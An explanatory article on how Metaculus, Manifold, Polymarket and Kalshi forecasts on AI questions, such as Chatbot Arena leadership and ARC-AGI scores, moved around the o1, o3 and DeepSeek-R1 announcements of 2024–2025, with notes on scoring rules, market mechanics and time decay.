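# How forecasting platforms and prediction markets reacted to o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, 2024–2025

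## The three announcements, the forecasting platforms and how to measure a move

Forecasting platforms are websites that combine many people's estimates of the chance of a future event into one public figure. On Metaculus, users enter a probability. On the prediction markets Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, users buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the crowd's probability. In 2024 and 2025, people used such sites to forecast many questions about artificial intelligence, including which company would have the top model at the end of a month, whether a program would solve a given set of puzzles by a given date, and in what year general AI would arrive.

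Three announcements gave forecasters a reason to change their predictions. The American company OpenAI presented o1 on 12 September 2024 and o3 on 20 December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Because the dates are exact, the forecasts before and after each announcement can be compared with what eventually happened. The comparison is complicated because the platforms produce their forecasts in different ways, and a forecast can move a long way without any news.

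### What was new in o1, o3 and R1

An ordinary language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o starts writing its answer at once. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of it as an extension of the familiar trick of telling a model to "think step by step". According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 also learned through its training to catch its own mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that were not working.

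o1 was surprising partly because of the size of the jump in scores. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts. It was also surprising that o1 scored better the longer it ran on a problem. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling the new method differ substantially from the limits on scaling the old one, so anyone who had extrapolated AI progress from the old method now had to consider both.

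OpenAI did not release that model on 12 September. Users got o1-preview, an early version that solved 45% of the AIME problems with one attempt at each. Human raters preferred it to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, mathematics and data analysis, but not for some tasks that depend on ordinary language. This matters for bets on Chatbot Arena because its voters ask about all kinds of topics. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers.

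The gap between announcement and product was even wider for o3. OpenAI presented results on the last day of a twelve-day series of launches but did not release the model. The result that drew most attention came from ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can infer a new rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation. OpenAI's models had previously taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had rarely praised language models, but it wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". OpenAI also reported that o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems.

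Only OpenAI and its invited testers could use the version of o3 demonstrated in December 2024, which was never released to the public. The model that OpenAI (2025) released as o3 on 16 April 2025 was different. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes. The December version used more computation than was available to the public one, and OpenAI had trained it partly on ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles. The April version accepted images, was tuned for chat and had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI. It scored well below the December version on the same puzzles. Forecasters in December were therefore estimating the probable consequences of a demonstration. Whether a question resolved Yes could depend on its resolution criteria, the written rules for settling it, and specifically on whether they required a public model or only a result.

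R1, by contrast, was fully available on the day it was announced. DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance on par with o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. It published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under the MIT License, which lets anyone download, alter and sell the model. It charged $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $2.19 per million tokens of output. Verdict, a technology news site, compared a DeepSeek price of $0.14 with $7.50 at OpenAI, but the $0.14 applies only to input that DeepSeek's servers have already stored from an earlier request. o1 had reached these scores four months before, but people had not expected a Hangzhou laboratory spun out of a hedge fund to match them so soon, so cheaply and with open weights.

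News of R1 also took days to reach the mainstream technology and financial press, which began covering it in late January, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*. Comparing prices on 19 and 21 January would therefore capture the specialists' reaction but miss most of everyone else's.

### How Metaculus produces a number

Metaculus users submit probabilities. Unlike traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, they buy no shares and stake no money, as Metaculus explains in *Less Noise, More Truth*. They compete for leaderboard places, medals and tournament prizes. Older accounts of the site mention "points", which Metaculus now calls obsolete. The current scores compare a user with either chance or other users.

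Scoring has to reward honest forecasts, so Metaculus uses proper scoring rules, under which a user's true belief has the best expected score. Its *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a rule that rewards exaggeration instead. Under that rule, a user's score is the probability they had put on whatever happened. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 by saying 80%, but 0.80 by saying 100%.

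Metaculus's headline figure is the community prediction, a weighted median of each user's latest forecast. The site orders these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the n-th a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 400 forecasters, the newest 20 forecasts carry about two-fifths of the weight and the newest 26 about half. A small group with new forecasts can therefore move the figure, but one user who jumps from 10% to 95% barely shifts it, because a median doesn't depend on how far out an outlier lies.

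The weights depend on a forecast's place in the order of submission, not its age in days. After big news, new forecasts can dominate a busy question within hours, but on a neglected one, forecasts from months ago may still hold most of the weight, and the community prediction then lags behind what the same people would answer today. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and Mackay, 2024) addresses this with a method that estimates when opinion last shifted and gives most weight to forecasts made since then, and it reports that the method beats standard ways of averaging. Metaculus has also made forecasts lapse after 10% of a question's lifetime unless the user renews them, though that is still three years for a question open for thirty.

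### How markets produce a number, and what thin trading does to it

Manifold's users trade in mana (written Ṁ), a play currency. They mostly trade with a program, an automated market maker, which always quotes a price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out the rule it follows. The program holds a stock of y Yes shares and n No shares, each of which pays 1 unit if its side wins, and the price of Yes is n/(n + y). When a trader spends x on Yes, the program turns the payment into x new shares of each kind, adds them to its stock, and hands over as many Yes shares, q, as will bring the product of the two stocks back to where it was:

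(y + x − q)(n + x) = yn, which gives q = x(n + x + y)/(n + x).

If a market holds 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares, the price is 50%. A trader who spends Ṁ10 on Yes receives about 19.1 shares and moves the price to 54.8%. If the market holds 1,000 of each, the same Ṁ10 moves the price only to 50.5%. The two moves differ in size even though the trader has the same information in both cases.

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how well other traders correct a price move that has no information behind it. In each of 817 Manifold markets, they randomly chose to buy enough Yes to raise the price by 5 points, buy enough No to lower it by 5, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days. Prices drifted back, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders corrected better, as did those where traders could check the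 same question on another platform. A follow-up on Manifold markets whose currency converted into dollars gave broadly similar results, so play money alone does not explain the lasting effect.

The paper also found that Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall (events priced at 70% happen about 70% of the time), so the earlier finding is no reason to ignore the site. But it does mean that a move has to be above a certain size to count as evidence that traders in general reacted. If a question with a few dozen traders moved by 5 points in the week o3 was announced and stayed there for a month, one person with a hunch could have caused it.

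Polymarket and Kalshi sell contracts that pay 1 dollar or its equivalent if an event happens, so a price of 37 cents is read as a 37% probability. Traders on these sites deal mainly with each other, through standing offers to buy and sell. Rasooly and Rozzi put Polymarket's 2024 trading volume at about $7 billion and describe volumes on Kalshi that peaked around $1 billion. These totals cover whole sites and are a poor guide to trading on any one question. When few people have posted offers, the best bid may be 20 cents and the best ask 30 cents, and the published price then depends on which of the two a trader last accepted.

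Using real money also distorts prices near zero and one dollar. If Yes trades at 3 cents on something that will certainly not happen this year, a trader can buy No at 97 cents and collect a dollar in twelve months, a return of about 3%. In late 2024 a US Treasury bill paid more. Unless the platform pays interest on the stake, traders have little reason to push the price to zero, so the last few cents of a long-dated contract's price mean very little.

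### Measuring the size of a move

A rise from 10% to 20% is a larger move than a rise from 50% to 60%, even though both are ten points, because it doubles the probability. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the first rise is 0.81 and the second is 0.41.

For someone who updates by Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds is the logarithm of how many times likelier the news was if the event is going to happen than if it is not. A gain of 0.81 corresponds to news that was 2.25 times as likely, and a gain of 0.41 to news that was 1.5 times as likely. Changes in log-odds can be compared across questions, whatever probability they started from. Near 0% and 100%, however, small moves in probability produce large changes in log-odds. A rise from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, and on a thin market a single small purchase may cause it. For questions that ask for a date, such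 as the year in which general AI will arrive, the natural measure is how far the median date shifts.

### Allowing for the calendar

Many AI questions have the form "will X happen by date D?", and their probability should fall on every day on which X fails to happen. This is time decay, and it needs no news. Suppose X is equally likely to occur on any day, at a constant rate λ. The chance that it occurs within a time T is p = 1 − e^(−λT). Once only a fraction f of that time is left and X has not occurred, the chance is 1 − e^(−λfT), which is the same as

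1 − (1 − p)^f.

A forecast of 50% falls to 29% halfway through the period and to 16% with a quarter of the time left. The fall from 50% to 29% is 0.88 in log-odds, more than the rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who compared the price on two dates without knowing the formula could easily think the crowd had lost confidence.

An invented example shows how the correction works. A forecast stands at 20% with a year to go, jumps to 50% after an announcement, and is at 25% six months later. Time decay alone would have brought 50% down to 29%, so only the last four points of the fall count as a reversal, meaning a return toward the old forecast beyond the effect of time decay. The old forecast would also have decayed, from 20% to 11%. The announcement opened a gap of 1.39 in log-odds between the two forecasts, and 1.04 of that gap remains, so three-quarters of the move held.

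The constant rate is a simplification, because AI news arrives unevenly. Companies launch models in clusters, and most of the uncertainty about a contest ends on its closing date. Prices on some questions do not decay in this way. In a market on which company will lead a leaderboard on 31 December, the current leader wins if nothing changes, so quiet weeks push its price up.

### Telling overreaction from bad luck

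If a forecast uses all the information available, its expected next change is zero. Suppose a forecaster says 40% today and expects to say 50% next week. She already has grounds for 50%, so she should say it now. After that, only new information should change her forecast, and the change could go either way. One test for bias is therefore whether the later changes in a forecast after a piece of news average out to zero.

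Time decay follows this rule even though it only lowers the forecast. In the 50% example, there is a 29.3% chance that the event has happened by half-time, which puts the forecast at 100%. In the other 70.7% of cases, the forecast has fallen to 29.3%. The possible jump to 100% offsets the decline, so the average forecast is still 0.293 + 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.50.

One reversal therefore proves very little. Suppose a forecast rises from 20% to 60% on the news, then falls back. If 60% was right, 40% of such questions still resolve No, and their forecasts must drop to 20% or below along the way. Some questions that resolve Yes also drop that far before recovering. In total, up to half of all fair 60% forecasts will return to 20% or lower at some point. Evidence of overreaction requires many questions on which the price fell, on average, after the jump. Three announcements can supply dozens of questions,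 but those questions depend on the same news. If o3 disappoints, every market that rose on o3 falls with it, and counting them as separate failures would overstate the evidence.

It is also safer to fix the measurement dates before looking at the prices. If an analyst uses the following week's highest price as the "after" figure, the price will tend to fall back afterwards, because a peak includes random upward noise.

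*Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that forecasts were less accurate on questions where the community had updated more. Forecasters may have updated too readily, but it is just as possible that hard questions produce both more news and more mistakes. The correlation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### What survives of the record

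For many of these questions, the only record of the forecast on a given day is an archived copy of the question's page, which often shows one price and little else. For example, an archived copy of the Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* shows a 60% chance, 43 traders and a sum of Ṁ5,084, but no date for the 60%.

The date an archive stored a page is only the latest possible date for the price shown, because websites often serve a version prepared earlier. A copy stored on 22 December 2024 may show the forecast from 19 December, before o3 was announced, and anyone who reads it as the response to o3 will wrongly conclude that traders barely reacted. The newest comment or the number of forecasters sometimes helps to date the data. If two copies from different days match in all these details, they probably hold the same data. Where good copies exist only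 for 10 December and 5 January, for example, the difference between them also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those weeks.

Metaculus's own history is more stable in one respect: when a user withdraws a forecast, the community prediction changes only from that day on. But until November 2024 Metaculus also published a separate "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better records, so an old quotation of a Metaculus forecast may refer to either.

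ARC Prize has twice recalculated the costs in its December 2024 post on o3, using OpenAI's public price for o1-pro in March 2025 and for o3-pro in December 2025. The post's current cost per puzzle therefore differs from the one forecasters saw when they revised their predictions.

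## Markets on which company has the top model, from o1 to the end of 2025

In 2024 and 2025, Polymarket ran a series of markets on which company would have the best AI model on the last day of a month, and another for the last day of 2025. The winner was the company whose model had the highest Chatbot Arena score at a fixed hour, so prices depended on Arena users' votes and the details of the market rules.

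### What the contract pays on

Chatbot Arena turns its users' votes into scores much as chess federations rate players. A model that scores d points above another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, or about 53% with a 20-point lead and about 64% with a 100-point lead.

*Will ChatGPT have the top AI model on December 31*, a page on Struct, which tracks Polymarket trades, reproduces the rules of the contract on OpenAI for the end of 2024. The contract resolved Yes if a ChatGPT model had the highest score, by any margin, in the Arena's score table at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. If the Arena's website was down at noon, the contract stayed open until it came back. The rules counted o1 as a ChatGPT model.

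If two models had the same score, the name that came first in the alphabet won. The December 2024 market listed products, so OpenAI's ChatGPT would have beaten Google's Gemini in a tie. The example in the January 2025 rules, in Struct's *Will another model be the top AI model on January 31*, uses company names, so Google would apparently have beaten OpenAI. By 2026 Polymarket had added finer tie-breaks ahead of the alphabetical one, according to Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*

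Rankings also depend on whether style control is on. This statistical adjustment tries to remove the advantage that long answers with headings and bullet points tend to have with voters. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of the Arena's table from 22 June 2025, gives each model's rank with and without it. With the adjustment, an xAI model fell from joint third to eighth, while an OpenAI model rose from joint third to joint second. A Google model was first either way that day, but the setting can decide which company's shares pay out when the top two are a few points apart.

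Polymarket's main contracts in the second half of 2025 used scores without style control, as in the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*. By September, though, the Arena's default view had style control on, according to the rules in Accrue's *Will Company I have the top AI model on September 30?*. Anyone who opened the leaderboard to check a bet could therefore see the wrong ranking. Polymarket also ran contracts on the default view, but they drew less money. Google won both November markets. Traders put $7.5 million through the one without style control, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, and $924,000 through the one with it, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of November?*.

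Kalshi used the same leaderboard, but its 2024 rules, which Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* quotes, went by the "rank" column and ignored the score. The Arena's ranks allow for statistical uncertainty, so models with close scores often share a rank. In the June 2025 table, five models with scores from 1419 to 1427 were all third. When models from different companies shared first place, Kalshi's contracts on both companies resolved No. Such a tie was possible, since two versions of GPT-4 had been level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024.

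The question of ties came up again in early January 2025, when Google and OpenAI shared first place according to Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025). If contracts had closed that day, Polymarket would have paid out on the company with the higher score, Kalshi under its 2024 rules would have paid out on neither, and this Manifold market would have named joint winners. Two platforms' prices for OpenAI can therefore differ because of the tie rule alone. The archived pages of Kalshi's rules do not include its prices from these months, so the prices cannot be compared.

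### What first place measures

Willison, in a 2025 post on criticism of the Arena, called it the standard place for "vibes-based evaluation". First place is a fair measure of popularity in everyday chat. It is a poor measure of progress on hard problems, and o1-preview shows how poor. On a mock AIME exam, Epoch AI's *o1-preview* gives it 31%, against 6% for the GPT-4o of May 2024. On the Arena, Klu's *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?* has it 20 points ahead of the GPT-4o of September, which is the 53 votes in 100 from above. A fivefold improvement in competition mathematics turned into a preference that an ordinary user would hardly notice. (The two GPT-4o versions differ, but probably not enough to change the picture.)

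Developers can also tune a model for the Arena. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that the version Meta released ranked lower because it had no such tuning. The text ranking is also only one of several, and DeFi Rate, a site that compares betting apps, warns that a model can lead the Arena's coding ranking without winning these markets.

The price of "OpenAI has the best model on 31 January" is a forecast of chat preferences and release schedules. It partly reflects who is ahead in AI, but it also depends a good deal on which company updated its chatbot last.

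### September 2024: o1-preview reaches the top

OpenAI already led the chatbot leaderboard when o1-preview came out on 12 September. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) reported that a new version of ChatGPT-4o had passed Google's experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro in mid-August with a score of 1314, 17 points higher.

In Klu's table for September, o1-preview scores 1355, ChatGPT-4o 1335, the smaller o1-mini 1324 and the best Gemini 1299. OpenAI led Google by 56 points, and would have led by 36 without o1. The new model therefore only made it less likely that a surprise from Google in the remaining two weeks would change which company was first at the end of September. Even a trader who thought o1 was the most important AI release of the year had no reason to move this market's price very far.

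The only dated forecast from those weeks comes from Metaculus' *Will a ChatGPT model be ranked #1 overall* (2024). The question opened on 16 September and closed the next day, with 28 forecasters and a community prediction of 79% that OpenAI would be first at the end of the quarter. It resolved Yes. The question allowed bots, so the 28 forecasters may include some.

No archived copy shows a real-money price on Polymarket or Kalshi from just before or just after o1-preview's release. The Metaculus question opened four days after the release, so it has no forecasts from before it. How much o1 moved these markets is therefore unknown, though someone could in principle reconstruct Polymarket's prices from its trades, which are on a public blockchain.

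Another Metaculus question from that autumn, *Will OpenAI's o1 remain the top LLM in all categories*, was much stricter, requiring o1 to still lead every Arena category on 30 December 2024. In an undated copy of the page, 80 forecasters gave this a 60% chance. That looks generous even without hindsight, and worse given what happened next, because OpenAI's own human raters had not preferred o1-preview on some language tasks, and losing a single category was enough for the question to resolve No.

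### The autumn contest with Google

Traders on Manifold's *Until what date will an OpenAI model hold the top position* bet on how long OpenAI would stay first without interruption. An undated copy, from about November 2024, shows 35% for 1 December, 33% for 1 January and 48% for 1 February. These numbers cannot all be right, since OpenAI could not hold the lead until February without also holding it until January. Only 19 people had traded.

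In mid-November Google's Gemini-Exp-1114 took first place. OpenAI regained the lead on 20 November with an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI advertised better creative writing, but *GPT-4o is #1 again* (2024), from the newsletter What's brewing in AI, took regaining the lead to be the update's main purpose. On 5 December the new GPT-4o stood first with a score of 1366, according to a question on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first*.

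o1-preview stayed at the top for about two months before an experimental Gemini model and a routine GPT-4o update replaced it. o1 was no worse at mathematics than before, but voters were mostly asking about other things.

OpenAI lost the lead again before the end of the year. The 31 December contract on ChatGPT last traded at a tenth of a cent, after $243,000 in trades by 505 traders. That contract counted o1 as a ChatGPT model, so the outcome that Metaculus had put at 60% for 30 December almost certainly did not happen either. OpenAI had presented o3 on 20 December, and it drew more attention than any other model that year, but this did not help holders of ChatGPT shares.

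### January 2025: a model nobody could vote on

The clearest evidence on o3 is a set of Polymarket odds that Mousterou (2025), a language-technology specialist, posted on Hugging Face on 3 January 2025, two weeks after o3 was announced. The odds of having the top model on 31 January were 83% for Google's Gemini, 13% for ChatGPT, 2% for Claude, 1% for Grok and 2% for all other companies together.

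Arena scores come from votes, and users can vote only on models that the developer has given to the Arena. OpenAI had not yet released o3, so it had no score and could not win the contract without one. It could affect the price only through the chance that it would appear on the leaderboard before the deadline.

If traders were certain that o3 would take first place as soon as the Arena listed it, the 13% implies that they gave a listing by 31 January at most a 13% chance. If they thought o3 would take first place only half the time, the maximum is 26%. Both maximums are too high, because some of the 13% must have been for OpenAI winning with another GPT-4o update, as it had in November.

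A developer can shorten the wait for a score by entering a model on the Arena anonymously before release. In August 2024 OpenAI tested ChatGPT-4o there for a week as "anonymous-chatbot", and the model had collected over 11,000 votes by the time its score became public. A model tested this way can take first place almost immediately. The main delay for o3 was that OpenAI did not release it until 16 April 2025.

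No copy of the January contract from before 20 December is available, so how far the price moved on the announcement is again unknown. It may have risen for a day or two and dropped back. The 3 January price shows that, with four weeks to go, traders correctly considered o3 close to irrelevant for this contract. Manifold's companion question, *Until what date will an Google model hold the top position*, settled mostly on 1 February 2025, which fits a Google win on 31 January.

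The public version of o3 also did not help traders who had bet on OpenAI and held their positions. On 27 May 2025 it ranked second on the Arena, behind a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that had 1446 points, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025).

### The year-end 2025 market

In early January 2025, OpenAI's odds were 33% in Polymarket's year-end market and 13% in its January market. An unreleased model should count for more in the longer contract, because the developer has time to release it, but almost every other company except Google also had higher odds in the year-end market. The table lists the surviving forecasts for 31 December 2025, in percent.

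| Forecast | Date | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, 59 traders | undated, probably 2024 | 21 | 39 | 9 | 18 |
| Polymarket, quoted by Manifold | a week into January 2025 | 36 | 33 | 12 | 10 |
| Manifold, 27 traders | undated, early 2025 | 44 | 26 | 14 | 6 |
| Manifold, 115 traders | about April 2025 | 47 | 24 | 10 | 7 |
| Polymarket, at the close | end of December 2025 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

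xAI was priced at 1% in the January contract and 12% in the year-end one, and Anthropic at 2% and 10%. When a contest has longer to run, the leader's advantage shrinks and the others share what it loses. Some of OpenAI's extra 20 points may have been due to o3, but the prices don't show how much.

A comparison over time does not show an o3 effect either. The copy with 59 traders has OpenAI well ahead, at 39% to Google's 21%. It lacks a comment about a "2025 bump" that appears in the copy with 115 traders, so it is probably from 2024. If it predates o3, OpenAI's position was worse after the announcement than before it. This is weak evidence, because the two forecasts come from different platforms with different tie rules, and Google had regained the lead in the meantime. Still, no surviving price supports the claim that o3 raised OpenAI's odds for the end of 2025.

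Grok 3 had a larger effect on the leaderboard than on xAI's year-end price. The Manifold market's creator had named xAI as the dark horse because of Grok 3. xAI released the model in February 2025 and it topped the Arena. Polymarket then opened a contract on whether it would stay there, described in Struct's *Will Grok remain the #1 model through March 31*. By 14 April xAI was third among the companies, according to Good Judgment Open's *Among the best (highest ranked) large language model (LLM) of each organization* (2025). Its year-end price was 12% before the release and about 10% in the spring. Traders evidently expected a lead on the Arena to last only weeks, as this one did. Grok 3 would have counted for more under a design like that of Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, whose contracts paid if a company had the top score at any time up to 31 December, ties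 included.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in late March and changed the market more. In comments on the 115-trader Manifold market, written almost nine months before the deadline, one trader considered OpenAI underpriced at 19% and Google a little overpriced on the strength of a single great release. Another thought the two companies were level and that the question would go to whichever released a model closest to 31 December, but leaned towards Google because it was releasing models slightly more often and seemed to care more about the leaderboard. OpenAI recovered to 24%, but a separate Manifold market on whether it would top the Arena on the same date stood at 40% in an undated listing beside the question on Google's lead, a gap that could persist with so few traders.

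In Metaculus' *Will an OpenAI model be ranked #1 overall* (2025), 83 forecasters as of 15 June gave OpenAI a 35% chance of being first at the end of the month, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 20% to 60%. A week later Google clearly led the leaderboard, where its best model had 1480 points and OpenAI's best had 1427. Voting alone doesn't close a 53-point gap in eight days, so the forecasters must have been betting mostly on a new release.

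OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The same day, Goldman (2025) asked in *Fortune*, *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* The August contract on whether OpenAI would have the top model became the most volatile of those with surviving prices. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the average prices its top traders paid. One paid 16.2 cents for Yes shares, and another paid 26.8 cents for No shares, which implies a Yes price of about 73 cents. OpenAI's odds therefore ranged at least from 16% to 73%. The list has no dates, so it doesn't show how much of this movement happened on launch day.

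Google won August, and it also won September and October, according to Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* and *Which company has best AI model end of October?* Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in the first half of the year, stayed ahead after OpenAI's much-anticipated launch. On 30 September it was first with 1456 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025). It was also first on 10 November, with 1452, according to Good Judgment Open's question for November 2026.

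OpenAI released another model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than three weeks before the market on the top model closed, but still lost. This counts against the idea that the latest release would win. Several Polymarket accounts had bet on a new OpenAI model by 13 December, and four of them made over $13,000 between them, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Knowing the release date was also an advantage in the market on the top model, but it would not have been enough to pick the winner.

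The year-end market resolved to Google on 31 December 2025, and the contracts on OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the other companies resolved No, according to Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?*. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists a total volume of $31.1 million, but that overstates trading on the leading contenders. The largest share, $8.7 million, was traded on Microsoft, whose contract closed at a tenth of a cent. Google and OpenAI, the two favourites in January, accounted for $7 million together. A trader who bought Google at 36 cents in the first week of January, shortly after the o3 demonstration, nearly tripled the stake.

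## ARC-AGI markets after o3

Traders on the Chatbot Arena markets could ignore o3 because nobody could vote on it. But the o3 demonstration included an ARC-AGI score, and forecasters had several open questions about when an AI system would reach 85%. o3 passed that mark on 20 December 2024, but only in its most expensive runs, and the model was closed and unreleased. Whether a question resolved Yes therefore depended on its rules about cost and openness.

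### The scores of 20 December 2024

An ARC-AGI puzzle consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns one grid in each pair into the other, for example by removing everything except the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the second year's contest, the puzzles assume knowledge only of ideas that children typically acquire before the age of four, such as objects, basic topology and simple arithmetic.

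ARC Prize tested o3 on 400 public puzzles and on 100 semi-private ones, which it uses to check for overfitting. At OpenAI's request, it ran o3 at a low-compute setting with 6 samples per puzzle and a high-compute setting with 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute. The table gives the scores in percent. Scores for the other systems come from ARC Prize's 2024 leaderboard.

| System | Semi-private set | Public set |
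|---|---|---|
| o3, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5 | 91.5 |
| o3, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7 | 82.8 |
| Jeremy Berman's program | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Ryan Greenblatt's program | 43 | 42 |
| o1-preview | 18 | 21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 9 |

How surprising this was depends on the comparison. o1-preview, released three months earlier, had scored 18%, so o3's 75.7% looked like a large jump. But people who followed the leaderboard already knew that software built around an ordinary language model could score far higher than the model alone. Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had used GPT-4o, which scores 5% unaided, to get a result first announced as 51%. *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* recounts how this result, a week after ARC Prize launched its contest in 2024, shocked many people working on the puzzles. For people who followed the leaderboard, the score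 to beat in December was Berman's 53.6%.

The contest is separate from that leaderboard. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, contest entries compete for money and run without internet access, under a strict compute limit, on a private set of puzzles. ARC-AGI-Pub, the leaderboard open to commercial models, offers no prizes. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, under a compute limit about a thousandth of ARC-AGI-Pub's. The best open-source entry scored about 53%.

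o3 was nowhere near the contest's limits. At the price that ARC Prize's post now uses, $80 per million tokens, the cheap run on the semi-private set cost $2,680, or about $26 per puzzle. The expensive run cost $456,000, or $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. ARC-AGI-Pub had a spending limit of $10,000, so the 75.7% took first place there and the 87.5% did not count.

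ARC Prize set its grand prize threshold at 85% because it considered that score high enough to call the test solved and low enough to allow for flaws in the test. o3's expensive run scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles, which is 2.5 points above the threshold, with a standard error of about 3.3 points. Its 91.5% on the 400 public puzzles was more clearly above the threshold.

### The question that resolved the same day

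The Metaculus question *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved on 20 December 2024. No o3 run costing under $10,000 had reached 85% on either set, so Metaculus must have accepted one of the more expensive runs.

The community prediction had been 8 July 2026, about eighteen and a half months too late. The middle half of the forecast ran from June 2025 to March 2028, so forecasters had given less than a 25% chance to a date before mid-2025. Only four people had made a forecast since the question opened on 24 July 2024, too few to treat the miss as a crowd's error. Their combined forecast earned a baseline score of 0.4, barely better than chance.

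Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* had an almost identical title and six forecasters. In a copy stored in February 2025, the median is February 2026 and the question is still open. Perhaps its rules were stricter, the copy holds an older version of the page, or Metaculus had not yet resolved the question. Ten forecasts on two questions are too few to show what Metaculus users as a group expected on ARC-AGI before o3.

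### Nine puzzles short of a Yes

Greenblatt had also opened a Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, for people who wanted to bet on commercial models. It had separate options for 1 January 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2030. His rules allowed any model but limited spending to roughly ARC-AGI-Pub's $10,000 and excluded systems that looked heavily overfitted.

o3 failed that test in both settings. The expensive run on the public set scored 91.5%, but 9.5 billion tokens at $80 per million come to $760,000. The cheap run scored 82.8%, about nine puzzles out of 400 short of the mark. (ARC Prize's post lists $66,772 for the cheap run, which would also break the limit. That figure works out at about $600 per million tokens and apparently dates from an earlier price. At $80 the run would have cost about $8,900.)

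The option for 1 January 2025 resolved No, twelve days after an AI system scored 91.5% on the set of puzzles named in the title. One trader sold Ṁ477 of Yes shares around the time of the announcement and wrote that they had been punished for trading before reading the fine print. As late as March 2025, another trader was still telling Greenblatt that the option should resolve No because o3 had cost far too much.

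Traders remained confident about the next deadline. On Manifold, the 2026 option was at 91% on 20 June 2025 and 82% on 29 October. Only 64 of the 195 days between 20 June and the deadline were left by then, and time decay alone would have lowered the price to about 55%. By that estimate, traders had become more confident over the summer.

The price may also have been out of date, because hardly anyone was trading. Between June and October the number of traders went from 65 to 66 and the total traded from Ṁ56,000 to Ṁ57,000. The prices of the other options also suggest this. In June the chance was 91% by 2026 and 92% by 2028. If both were right, a system that had missed the 2026 deadline would have had only about one chance in nine of succeeding in the following two years, which anyone who put 91% on 2026 is unlikely to have believed. The last 8% or so probably reflected doubt about how the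 market would settle, or nobody bothering to correct the price. No copy from after October 2025 shows how the 2026 option resolved.

### The grand prize: the price before and after o3

Greenblatt's market was a variation on Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* Pfau's was much busier, with 202 traders and about Ṁ370,000 of trading by 16 December 2024, when its price was 49%. To win the prize, a system had to score 85% on the private set within the contest's compute limit, and its makers had to open-source it, so a commercial model like o3 could not enter.

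It could still help someone who did. One commenter pointed out that contestants might use distillation, training a small open model on a closed model's output. ARC Prize's post on o3 gave another reason for optimism, reporting that a large ensemble of cheap contest entries had scored 81% on the private set, only four points short. But o3 cost about $26 per puzzle even in its cheap setting, and the 2025 contest allowed about $0.42. The post also confirmed that the 2025 contest would come with ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. A trader who read the whole post therefore had much less reason to buy than one who saw only the headline.

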